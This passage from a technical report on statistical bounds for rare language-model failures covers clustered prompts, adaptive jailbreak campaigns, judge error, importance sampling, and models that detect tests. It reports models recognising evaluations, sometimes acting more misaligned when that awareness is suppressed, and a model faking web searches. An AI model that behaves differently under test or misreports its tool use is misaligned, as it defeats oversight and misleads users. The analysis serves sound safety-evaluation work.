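Redrawing one template can change the failure rate by up to 1/40, so McDiarmid's upper bound for a sample with no failures rises from 3.9% to 19%. Gaffke's method also works on template averages, but its upper bound on average severity, with severity capped at 100, rises from 0.299 to 7.2.

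The jackknife formula still applies to clusters of equal size, with clusters in place of single observations. If the three failures in Sample B came from three different templates, the cluster jackknife gives a standard error of 0.0017, the same as the prompt-level formula. If all three came from one template, removing that template lowers the failure rate from 0.003 to zero, and the standard error rises to 0.0030.

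Miller's clustered standard error, set out in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), is nearly identical when clusters are equal in size. It adds the products of deviations for every pair of questions in the same cluster to the ordinary variance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters for such methods, which underestimate the variance when there are too few. The tester's 40 templates are below that minimum. On a sample with no failures, every cluster-based standard error is zero, as are the prompt-level ones.

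### Several outputs per prompt

If a tester samples several outputs from each prompt, the independent unit is the prompt together with all its outputs, because outputs from the same prompt are correlated even when they differ. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, the correlation within prompts was 0.258. With 20 outputs per prompt, the design effect was 5.9, so 2,400 outputs gave as much information as 407 independent ones.

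Paraphrases and repeated outputs can occur together. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts each prompt, its paraphrases and all their outputs in one cluster. For one measurement, this reduced 195 prompt identifiers to 75 clusters.

The Claude 2 card discussed earlier counted 4 of 328 prompts as failures after sampling five outputs from each. If a prompt counted as a failure when at least one of its outputs was worse than the standard refusal, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 outputs failed, an observed rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per output. The card also mentions that, for one of the four prompts, the attack disrupted the model in about half of the sampled outputs, which Kaur reads as correlation within a cluster. Reporting the number of failed outputs for each prompt would have let readers estimate this correlation and the failure rates per prompt and per output.

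Standard errors computed by repeatedly sampling outputs on a fixed list of prompts also leave out the variation from which prompts happened to be selected. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compute such standard errors in *Scoring What Matters* when they compare versions of a model. They state that these errors treat the prompts and the judge's scores as fixed, so they cover only the randomness of the outputs.

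Angell and colleagues showed that the rate per prompt rises with the number of outputs. The size of the rise depends on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 50 unmodified harmful requests, and every request drew at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase. The author's informal reading found a real success for about 42% of the requests.

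### Attackers who build on earlier attempts

An adaptive attacker's whole campaign counts as one trial because each prompt depends on the answers before it. Kaur adds that an independent repetition must start over with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. If ten such campaigns of 100 attempts each find nothing, the upper bound on a campaign's chance of success is 26%. Treating the attempts as 1,000 independent prompts would give an upper bound of 0.30% per prompt, and Kaur considers this the most likely way to misuse the framework in the evaluator's favor.

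Martingale methods allow some conclusions about single attempts. Let rₜ be the probability that attempt t succeeds, given everything that happened before it. Start with a score of 1. After each failed attempt, multiply the score by e^(rₜ), and after a success, set it to zero. The expected multiplier is (1 − rₜ)·e^(rₜ), which is never above 1, so the score is a supermartingale, a quantity that does not grow on average. Markov's inequality then limits the chance that it reaches 20 to 5%. If every attempt fails, the score equals e^(r₁ + … + rₙ). Therefore

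P(no success, and r₁ + … + rₙ ≥ ln 20) ≤ 5%.

The ceiling of about 3/n still holds, but it applies to the average success probability of the attempts this attacker made. After 1,000 failed attempts the ceiling is 0.3%, but one of those attempts could still have had a 90% chance of success. The ceiling also doesn't limit the success probability of attempt 1,001, or of a better attacker's attempts.

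*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses a supermartingale to decide whether to certify a system. After each trial, the tester multiplies a score by the ratio of the outcome's probability at an acceptable failure rate to its probability at a higher rate q. The tester may choose a new q before each trial, based on earlier results. The theorem limits the chance of wrongful certification if every trial's conditional failure rate is at least the q chosen for it. A system that fails only against a few unusual attacks does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not limit its chance of being certified.

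*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* bases its guarantee on independent trials. It warns that the guarantee does not cover adaptive attackers and can become invalid if the mix of attacks, the users or the judge changes.

### Prompts kept because they once worked

Developers save prompts that have caused failures and use them to test later models. A tester can draw independently from such an archive, but the resulting interval describes only the archive. To learn about newly discovered attacks, the tester has to repeat the search that produced the archive and count each complete run of that search as one independent draw.

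Selection also makes improvements look larger than they are. Suppose many prompts each have a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer, and a tester keeps only those that happened to succeed once. If the tester reruns them on the same model, about 1% will succeed, and the developer could mistake the drop from 100% for a fix.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compares failure rates in ChatGPT traffic with rates on OpenAI's archived "Challenging Prompts", which come from real conversations in which a model misbehaved.

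| GPT-5.4 failures | On archived prompts | In ChatGPT traffic, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The failure rate for violence was about 1,200 times as high on the archived prompts as in traffic. For extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, the archived prompts produced no failures, although some occurred in traffic. The archive's failure rates therefore aren't upper bounds on the rates in traffic, even though its prompts were chosen to be hard.

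### From the test population to deployment

A test result can be valid for the population its prompts were drawn from and still place no limit on the failure rate in deployment. Suppose a model fails only on one kind of prompt, which makes up one in a million prompts in the test population and half of deployment traffic. A test of 1,000 prompts would find no failures 99.9% of the time, but the failure rate in deployment would be 50%. Kaur makes this argument in general form and concludes that a claim about deployment requires a linking assumption, which relates the two populations.

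Kaur also compared benchmark prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from the LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset. The average similarity between benchmark prompts was 0.18 by a measure based on shared words and 0.19 by a neural measure of meaning. The average similarity between benchmark prompts and user queries was 0.057 and 0.055, respectively. By two measures of distance between whole distributions, however, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries.

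This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, but few people would expect them to. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains little information about determined attackers, who matter most for catastrophic harm, and the benchmarks may closely resemble those attackers' prompts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle whether they do. Distance between texts is also an indirect measure, because two similar prompts can have very different failure rates.

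A tester who knows how common each prompt is in both populations can weight the test outcomes to draw conclusions about deployment. Let w(x) be the density of prompt x in deployment divided by its density in the test. The deployment failure rate is then the expected value of w(X)·B over test prompts, provided that the test population includes every prompt that can occur in deployment. If w never exceeds a known limit W, each weighted outcome lies between 0 and W, so the ceiling for a clean test of 1,000 independent prompts is 0.299% times W, or 15% for W = 50.

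Without a known limit W on the ratios, a weighted outcome is unbounded, like severity, so Bahadur and Savage's argument rules out a finite ceiling. A tester cannot estimate W from the test prompts alone, because prompts missing from the sample may have the largest ratios. Testers rarely know either density.

An alternative is to draw the test prompts from real use. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to a user's message, and generated the next answer with a new model. The predicted failure rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates observed after release. The worst GPT-5.4 prediction was for "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the large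 errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Outside testers lack access to private conversations, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that public conversations from the WildChat dataset can also predict failure rates to some extent. For OpenAI models, 95% of their predictions were within a factor of 11 of the observed rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure related to tool use and longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

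These results support a linking assumption for failures common enough to count in both places. They don't test it for rarer ones.

### Errors by the automated judge

Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the rate f at which a judge flags outputs can be solved for the true failure rate a:

a = (f − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which testers estimate from human-labeled outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when TPR − FPR is small.

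Judges' error rates vary widely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. The model caught 61 of 70 matching pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 non-matching pairs. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a safety judge missed 26 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged about 10 safe ones in a sample of 270. The reported error rates of 9.6% and 3.7% are shares of all 270 answers. The judge's reported precision implies that it missed about 13% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

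The correction for the judge's errors often gives a negative rate when failures are rare. With GPT-5.4's error rates on the matching task, it turns an observed rate of 1% into −2.6%, because the judge would flag 3.2% of outputs even if none were positive. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the judge's error rates on a film dataset from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates there were below zero.

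An upper bound on a does not require the judge's false-positive rate. False alarms can only raise the flagged rate f, so a is at most f/TPR, where TPR is the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches. To bound a, the tester can divide an upper bound on f by a lower bound on TPR.

| Share of harmful outputs the judge catches | Ceiling after 1,000 independent, unflagged outputs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30% |
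| 87% | 0.34% |
| 20% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 6.0% |

The lower rows are realistic. A judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in a deployed transaction agent. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), small judge models classified harmful compliance as evasion and under-reported successful attacks more than twentyfold. One of them agreed with a much stronger judge on nearly four-fifths of the outputs, so high overall agreement does little to rule out this kind of under-reporting.

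The tester also has to measure the judge's accuracy on the kind of output being tested. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for outputs that one safety judge had flagged as harmful, and people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On balanced samples of these outputs, four other judges did little better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the model. Best-of-N, an attack that can make 10,000 attempts per request, accumulates false alarms. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after a correction. The study has no labels for unflagged outputs, so it can't estimate how often the judge misses harmful ones, and an upper bound on the failure rate depends on those misses.

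Asking the judge several times does not remove errors that the answers share. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated judgments of the same item. Different judges can also share errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong answer.

### Models that detect the test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one.

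Williams and colleagues found a larger gap with their own prompts and data. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. It seemed to base most of its judgments on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Both studies asked directly whether a transcript was a test, which measures what a model can detect. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model notices unprompted.

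Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they detect a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its remarks about being tested. In some cases this made the model more likely to take misaligned actions. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites similar results from Apollo Research and OpenAI. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. The same paper also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

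Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal how often it recognizes that it is being evaluated. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Suppose a model recognizes 98.9% of test prompts and always behaves well on those. If a test of 1,000 prompts finds no failures, only 11 of the prompts provide evidence about how the model behaves when it does not recognize a test. If those 11 are otherwise typical, the ceiling on its failure rate in that condition is 24%. In the worst case, which Kaur also considers, the model infers that it is being tested and adopts one policy throughout. The whole test is then a single trial, and the zero-failure ceiling is 95%.

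### What cluster and martingale bounds can repair

Cluster and martingale bounds account for sampling error when outcomes depend on one another. They do not cover errors from the choice of population, the judge or the model's behavior during the test, so assessing those errors requires other evidence.

| Problem | Independent unit | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Templates and paraphrases | Template | Cluster bounds, if the templates are independent draws |
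| Several outputs per prompt | Prompt with all its outputs | Cluster bounds |
| Adaptive attacks | Campaign | Repeated campaigns; martingale bounds for the attempts actually made |
| Prompts kept because they worked | One run of the search | A new search |
| Deployment prompts that differ from test prompts | Draw from deployment traffic | Real conversations, or weights with a known maximum |
| Judge misses | Human-labeled harmful output | A lower bound on the share the judge catches |
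| Test detection | Possibly the whole test | Tests the model cannot distinguish from real use |

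## Can biased sampling make rare failures common enough to measure?

A tester needs about 30 million independent trials without a failure to show by direct sampling that a failure rate is below 1 in 10 million. Importance sampling is meant to require fewer trials. The tester draws outputs from a second distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common, and weights each draw to correct for the bias. The weights are density ratios, like those that convert a test result into a deployment failure rate, but here the tester chooses which distribution to sample from.

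### Weighting the draws

Suppose the tester holds one prompt fixed and asks how often the model's random choices lead to a failure. Let T(y) be the probability that the tested model gives output y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal does. The tester draws n outputs from the proposal, gives each the weight W = T(y)/Q(y), and averages:

p̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ WᵢBᵢ.

The expected value of each term is

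Σ Q(y) · (T(y)/Q(y)) · B(y) = Σ T(y) · B(y) = p,

where the sums run over all outputs. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that the proposal can produce every failure that the tested model can. Language models produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to each one, so a tester with access to these probabilities can calculate W exactly.

Suppose the tested model fails on 1 output in 10,000, and the proposal fails on half of its outputs. If the proposal also produces different failures in the same relative proportions as the tested model, every failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 500 of 1,000 draws from the proposal are failures, and the estimate has a relative standard error of 3.2%. Direct sampling would need about 10 million draws for the same precision.

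### Rare failures become rare weights

Now suppose the tested model fails in two ways, and the proposal mostly produces the less common one.

| Kind of failure | Probability under the tested model | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| B | 0.00008 | 0.00001 | 8 |

In 99% of samples of 1,000 draws, kind B does not appear. The estimate is then about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate, and the normal 95% interval is 0.00002 plus or minus 0.000001. In the other 1%, a single failure of kind B usually raises the estimate to 0.008, 80 times the true rate. The estimate is right on average, but the interval contains the true rate only about 1% of the time.

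Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts:

Var(p̂) = (p²/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the proposal's failure rate, and χ² measures how much its mix of failures differs from the tested model's. The first term is small when the proposal fails often. In the example, half of the draws are failures and the first term is 1, but the second is about 64,000, so the variance is 6.4 times that of direct sampling.

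The outcome B is still 0 or 1, but the tester now averages W · B, which can be any non-negative number. Removing one draw can change the estimate by about W/n, so estimates of the failure rate have the same stability problem as estimates of average severity.

Long outputs make the problem worse because the weight of an output is the product of its token ratios. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The weights are then lognormal, so the exponential Efron-Stein inequality gives no upper-tail bound. E[W²] is finite but grows quickly with length, from 90 for 50 tokens to more than 10¹⁹ for 500. Real weights have a maximum because vocabulary and output length are limited, but it is usually far too large to give a useful bound.

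Angell and colleagues limit the ratios by mixing the tested model's probabilities into the proposal at each token. With an equal mix, no ratio can exceed 2, but the weight of a 100-token output can still reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. They can also switch to the tested model after the first few tokens, which makes all later ratios 1.

### Effective sample size

Many testers divide by the total weight instead of n, which gives the self-normalized estimate

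p̂ = Σᵢ WᵢBᵢ / Σᵢ Wᵢ.

It is slightly biased but always lies between 0 and 1. Let W̃ₖ = Wₖ/ΣᵢWᵢ be the share of the total weight that draw k carries, and let p̂₋ₖ be the estimate without that draw. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári show that

p̂ − p̂₋ₖ = W̃ₖ · (Bₖ − p̂₋ₖ).

The leave-one-out difference is therefore at most W̃ₖ, and the removal form of the Efron-Stein inequality gives

Var(p̂) ≤ E[Σₖ W̃ₖ²].

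The reciprocal of the sum on the right is the effective sample size, n_eff = 1/ΣₖW̃ₖ². It equals n when all weights are equal and is close to 1 when one draw carries nearly all the weight. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, interpret it as the number of direct draws that would give an estimate of the same quality. They caution that n_eff is itself random, so it is hard to derive a finite-sample bound from it.

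A high effective sample size can be misleading because the tester computes it only from the weights in the sample. In the two-kinds example, harmless outputs have a weight of about 2. A typical sample contains 500 of these and 500 failures of kind A, so n_eff is 500. Yang and colleagues also compute the ratio for failures alone, which here is 100% because all the observed failures have the same weight. The true ratio, which includes kind B, is 0.003%. They warn that a failure region missing from the sample can make χ² arbitrarily large while the observed ratio stays high.

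The average weight over all draws, including harmless ones, is another check. Its expected value is 1 if the proposal covers the tested model's whole distribution, so an average well below 1 suggests that the proposal misses part of it. But missing kind B lowers the average by only 0.008%, which is too little to detect with 1,000 draws because the sampling error is about 3%.

### A ceiling from the non-failures

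Kuzborskij and Szepesvári use their semi-empirical inequality to prove a confidence bound for self-normalized estimates. It is a lower bound on the average of any outcome between 0 and 1, but a tester can turn it into an upper bound on the failure rate by applying it to non-failures. The outcome is then 1 − B, its true average is 1 − p, and its estimate is 1 − p̂. For independent draws with identically distributed weights, the result is

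p ≤ 1 − (N/n) · (1 − p̂ − ε),

with probability at least 1 − (n + 1)e^(−x) for any x ≥ 2, where

N = n − √(2xn · E[W²]),

V = (1/N²) · Σₖ (Wₖ² + E[W²]),

ε = √(2(2V + y) · (1 + ½ ln(1 + 2V/y)) · x),

and y is any positive number chosen in advance. If N or 1 − p̂ − ε is not positive, the ceiling is 1.

N is a lower limit on the total weight, derived from the light lower tail of non-negative variables. The factor N/n corrects for the bias of the self-normalized estimate. The proof of this correction treats a very likely event as certain inside an expectation. Allowing for the chance that the event doesn't happen subtracts at most another e^(−x) inside the brackets, or about 0.00005 for 1,000 draws at 95% confidence.

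The bound requires E[W²] but not a maximum weight. A tester can calculate E[W²] exactly if there are few possible draws and their probabilities are known. For example, suppose requests about weapons make up 1% of deployment traffic and the tester makes them half of the test. Each weapons request then has a weight of 0.02, every other prompt has a weight of 1.98, and E[W²] is 1.96. Text has too many possible outputs to compute the sum exactly. Yang and colleagues count about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of only ten tokens for the small model GPT-2.

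A tester can instead estimate a sharper version of V by simulation, as Kuzborskij and colleagues do in their later work. They repeatedly draw fresh weights and average the square of each weight's share of the total, which lies between 0 and 1 even when the weights have no limit. For a language model, this means generating more outputs, but nobody has to judge them. The bound in that work is also tighter, but it assumes that exactly one action in each situation earns a reward. It does not carry over directly to non-failures because a prompt usually has many harmless answers.

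The 2019 bound is very loose for rare failures. In the easiest case, the proposal is the tested model itself, so every weight is 1. After 1,000 draws without a failure, the bound gives a ceiling on the failure rate of 56%, compared with 0.3% for Clopper-Pearson. In the two-kinds example, the ceiling is about 80%. The bound is loose partly because it replaces (Bₖ − p̂₋ₖ)² with 1 in the leave-one-out formula, when this term is actually zero for a sample with no failures.

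A better proof could lower these ceilings, but not below 0.299%. The harmful outputs could be those with the highest weights, together making up 0.299% of the proposal's probability. Since weights average 1 under the proposal, these outputs would have at least 0.299% of the probability under the tested model. But 1,000 draws from the proposal would include none of them slightly more than 5% of the time, so the earlier argument against a lower ceiling applies here too. Unless we know where failures can occur, importance sampling cannot guarantee a lower ceiling than direct sampling with the same number of draws.

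A tester can get close to that limit by choosing at random, before each answer, whether to use the tested model or the proposal. If both are equally likely, no weight can exceed 2, however long the output is. When the weighted failures are negligible, Gaffke's method then gives a valid ceiling of about 0.6%, the same as for 500 direct draws without a failure.

Much lower estimates therefore depend on assuming that the proposal covers the important failures. Researchers have tested this assumption on events whose true rates they could measure another way.

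### Tests on language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often random inputs lead a small model to choose a particular next token. The model always picked its most likely token, so the randomness came only from the inputs. Across eight kinds of input, the paper's two importance-sampling methods had average error scores of 2.2 to 3.3, compared with 6.5 to 6.9 for a constant guess.

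More recent studies estimate the probability of an event over a model's random outputs. These include the studies by Angell and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, and *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026).

| Study | Models | Events | Reference for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters | Harmful answers to 313 queries; sycophancy and hallucination on 20 queries each | 10,000 direct samples per query |
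| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small (0.12 billion) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion) | 319 events in outputs of 10 to 50 tokens, mostly the appearance of a given token | Mostly averages of exact next-token probabilities |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B (8 billion) | Insecure code, with 41 rates to estimate | Direct counts of at least five failures |

Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws. Direct estimates are imprecise at that rate, since one failure in 10,000 samples (0.01%) gives a 95% interval from 0.00025% to 0.056%. They also left out queries for which direct sampling found no failures. For one query to the model Phi-4, their estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible direct test could check.

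Yang and colleagues chose simpler events so that they could check much lower rates. To find how often a given token appears, they generated ordinary outputs and added up the model's probability of choosing that token next at each position before its first appearance. Every output contributes to the reference value, even if the token never appears. This gave precise reference values for events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹.

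The samples come from a proposal model, which is a copy of the tested model with trained changes to its weights. On GPT-2 Small, for token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, estimates from 128 draws had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude. So for a typical event, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Direct sampling needed over 800 times as much computation on average to reach the same accuracy, even when the computation for training the proposal model was counted.

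Importance sampling had a smaller advantage for events that required three tokens. When the tokens had to appear in a set order, it was 35 times as efficient as direct sampling at a probability of about 1 in 800,000. For a more common event, with a probability of 0.26%, direct sampling was about 59 times as efficient because training the proposal took so much computation.

Yang and colleagues report a percentile because the average squared error can be misleading. Even an estimate far below the true probability p has a squared relative error of at most 1, while an estimate of 100p has one of 9,801. If large overestimates are too rare to appear in the repeated runs, a method that almost always underestimates can seem best. In one of their examples, the event with the worst estimates showed the largest apparent improvement over direct sampling.

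Reichherzer and colleagues compared importance sampling with an extrapolation. They used a family of models with a setting a, where a higher a makes insecure code more common. The failure rate P(a) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so the slope s of log P(a) equals the average, over failures, of the slope of each output's log-probability. One sample at a high setting a* therefore gives both the failure rate and s. If log P(a) is a straight line, the rate at a lower setting b is

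P(b) = P(a*) · e^((b − a*)s).

In the introductory example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at the high setting. The 41 rates ranged from a few in 100,000 to about 3%, and for 37 of them the extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. Each estimate used a batch of 1,024 judged outputs, plus a larger number of unjudged outputs to choose the setting.

Reweighting the same outputs was about as accurate on short expressions, where failures take a single form, but its estimates were sometimes far off on longer functions. The next table shows five of the 12 results for functions. Coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the failures at the high setting.

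| Direct failure rate | Coverage | Extrapolated rate ÷ direct rate (95% interval) | Reweighted rate ÷ direct rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 (0.75–2.31) | 0.013 (0.008–0.02) |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 (0.38–2.42) | 11 (0.19–52) |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 (0.06–0.26) | 0.041 (0.02–0.09) |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 (3.22–8.20) | 1.32 (0.85–2.11) |
| 0.72% | 100% | 1.21 (0.85–1.76) | 0.94 (0.66–1.36) |

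In the first row, the reweighted estimate is 77 times too low, and even the top of its interval is 50 times too low. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which cannot account for forms of failure missing from the sample. In the second row, one rare failure with a large weight makes the estimate 11 times too high. Extrapolation avoids most of these errors, but it assumes a straight line, and its estimate in the third row is eight times too low. Over all 12 rates for functions, the 95% interval included a ratio of 1 for seven extrapolated estimates and ten reweighted ones. A tester could not use coverage as a warning, because calculating it requires the direct failures that importance sampling is supposed to make unnecessary.

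None of these studies estimates average severity, though importance sampling could in principle help. If the proposal drew outputs in proportion to T(y) times their severity, every weighted severity would equal μ, so a single draw would be enough. But constructing this proposal requires knowing μ, and an approximation that misses the most severe failures would again give an estimate that is usually too low.

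The three recent studies also estimate the failure probability separately for each prompt, so a tester who wants the failure rate for a population of prompts has to average over a sample of them. Suppose importance sampling showed with certainty that the model almost never fails on any of 1,000 independently drawn prompts. The 95% ceiling for the population would still be 0.299%, because the model could fail every time on a 0.299% share of prompts that the sample missed.
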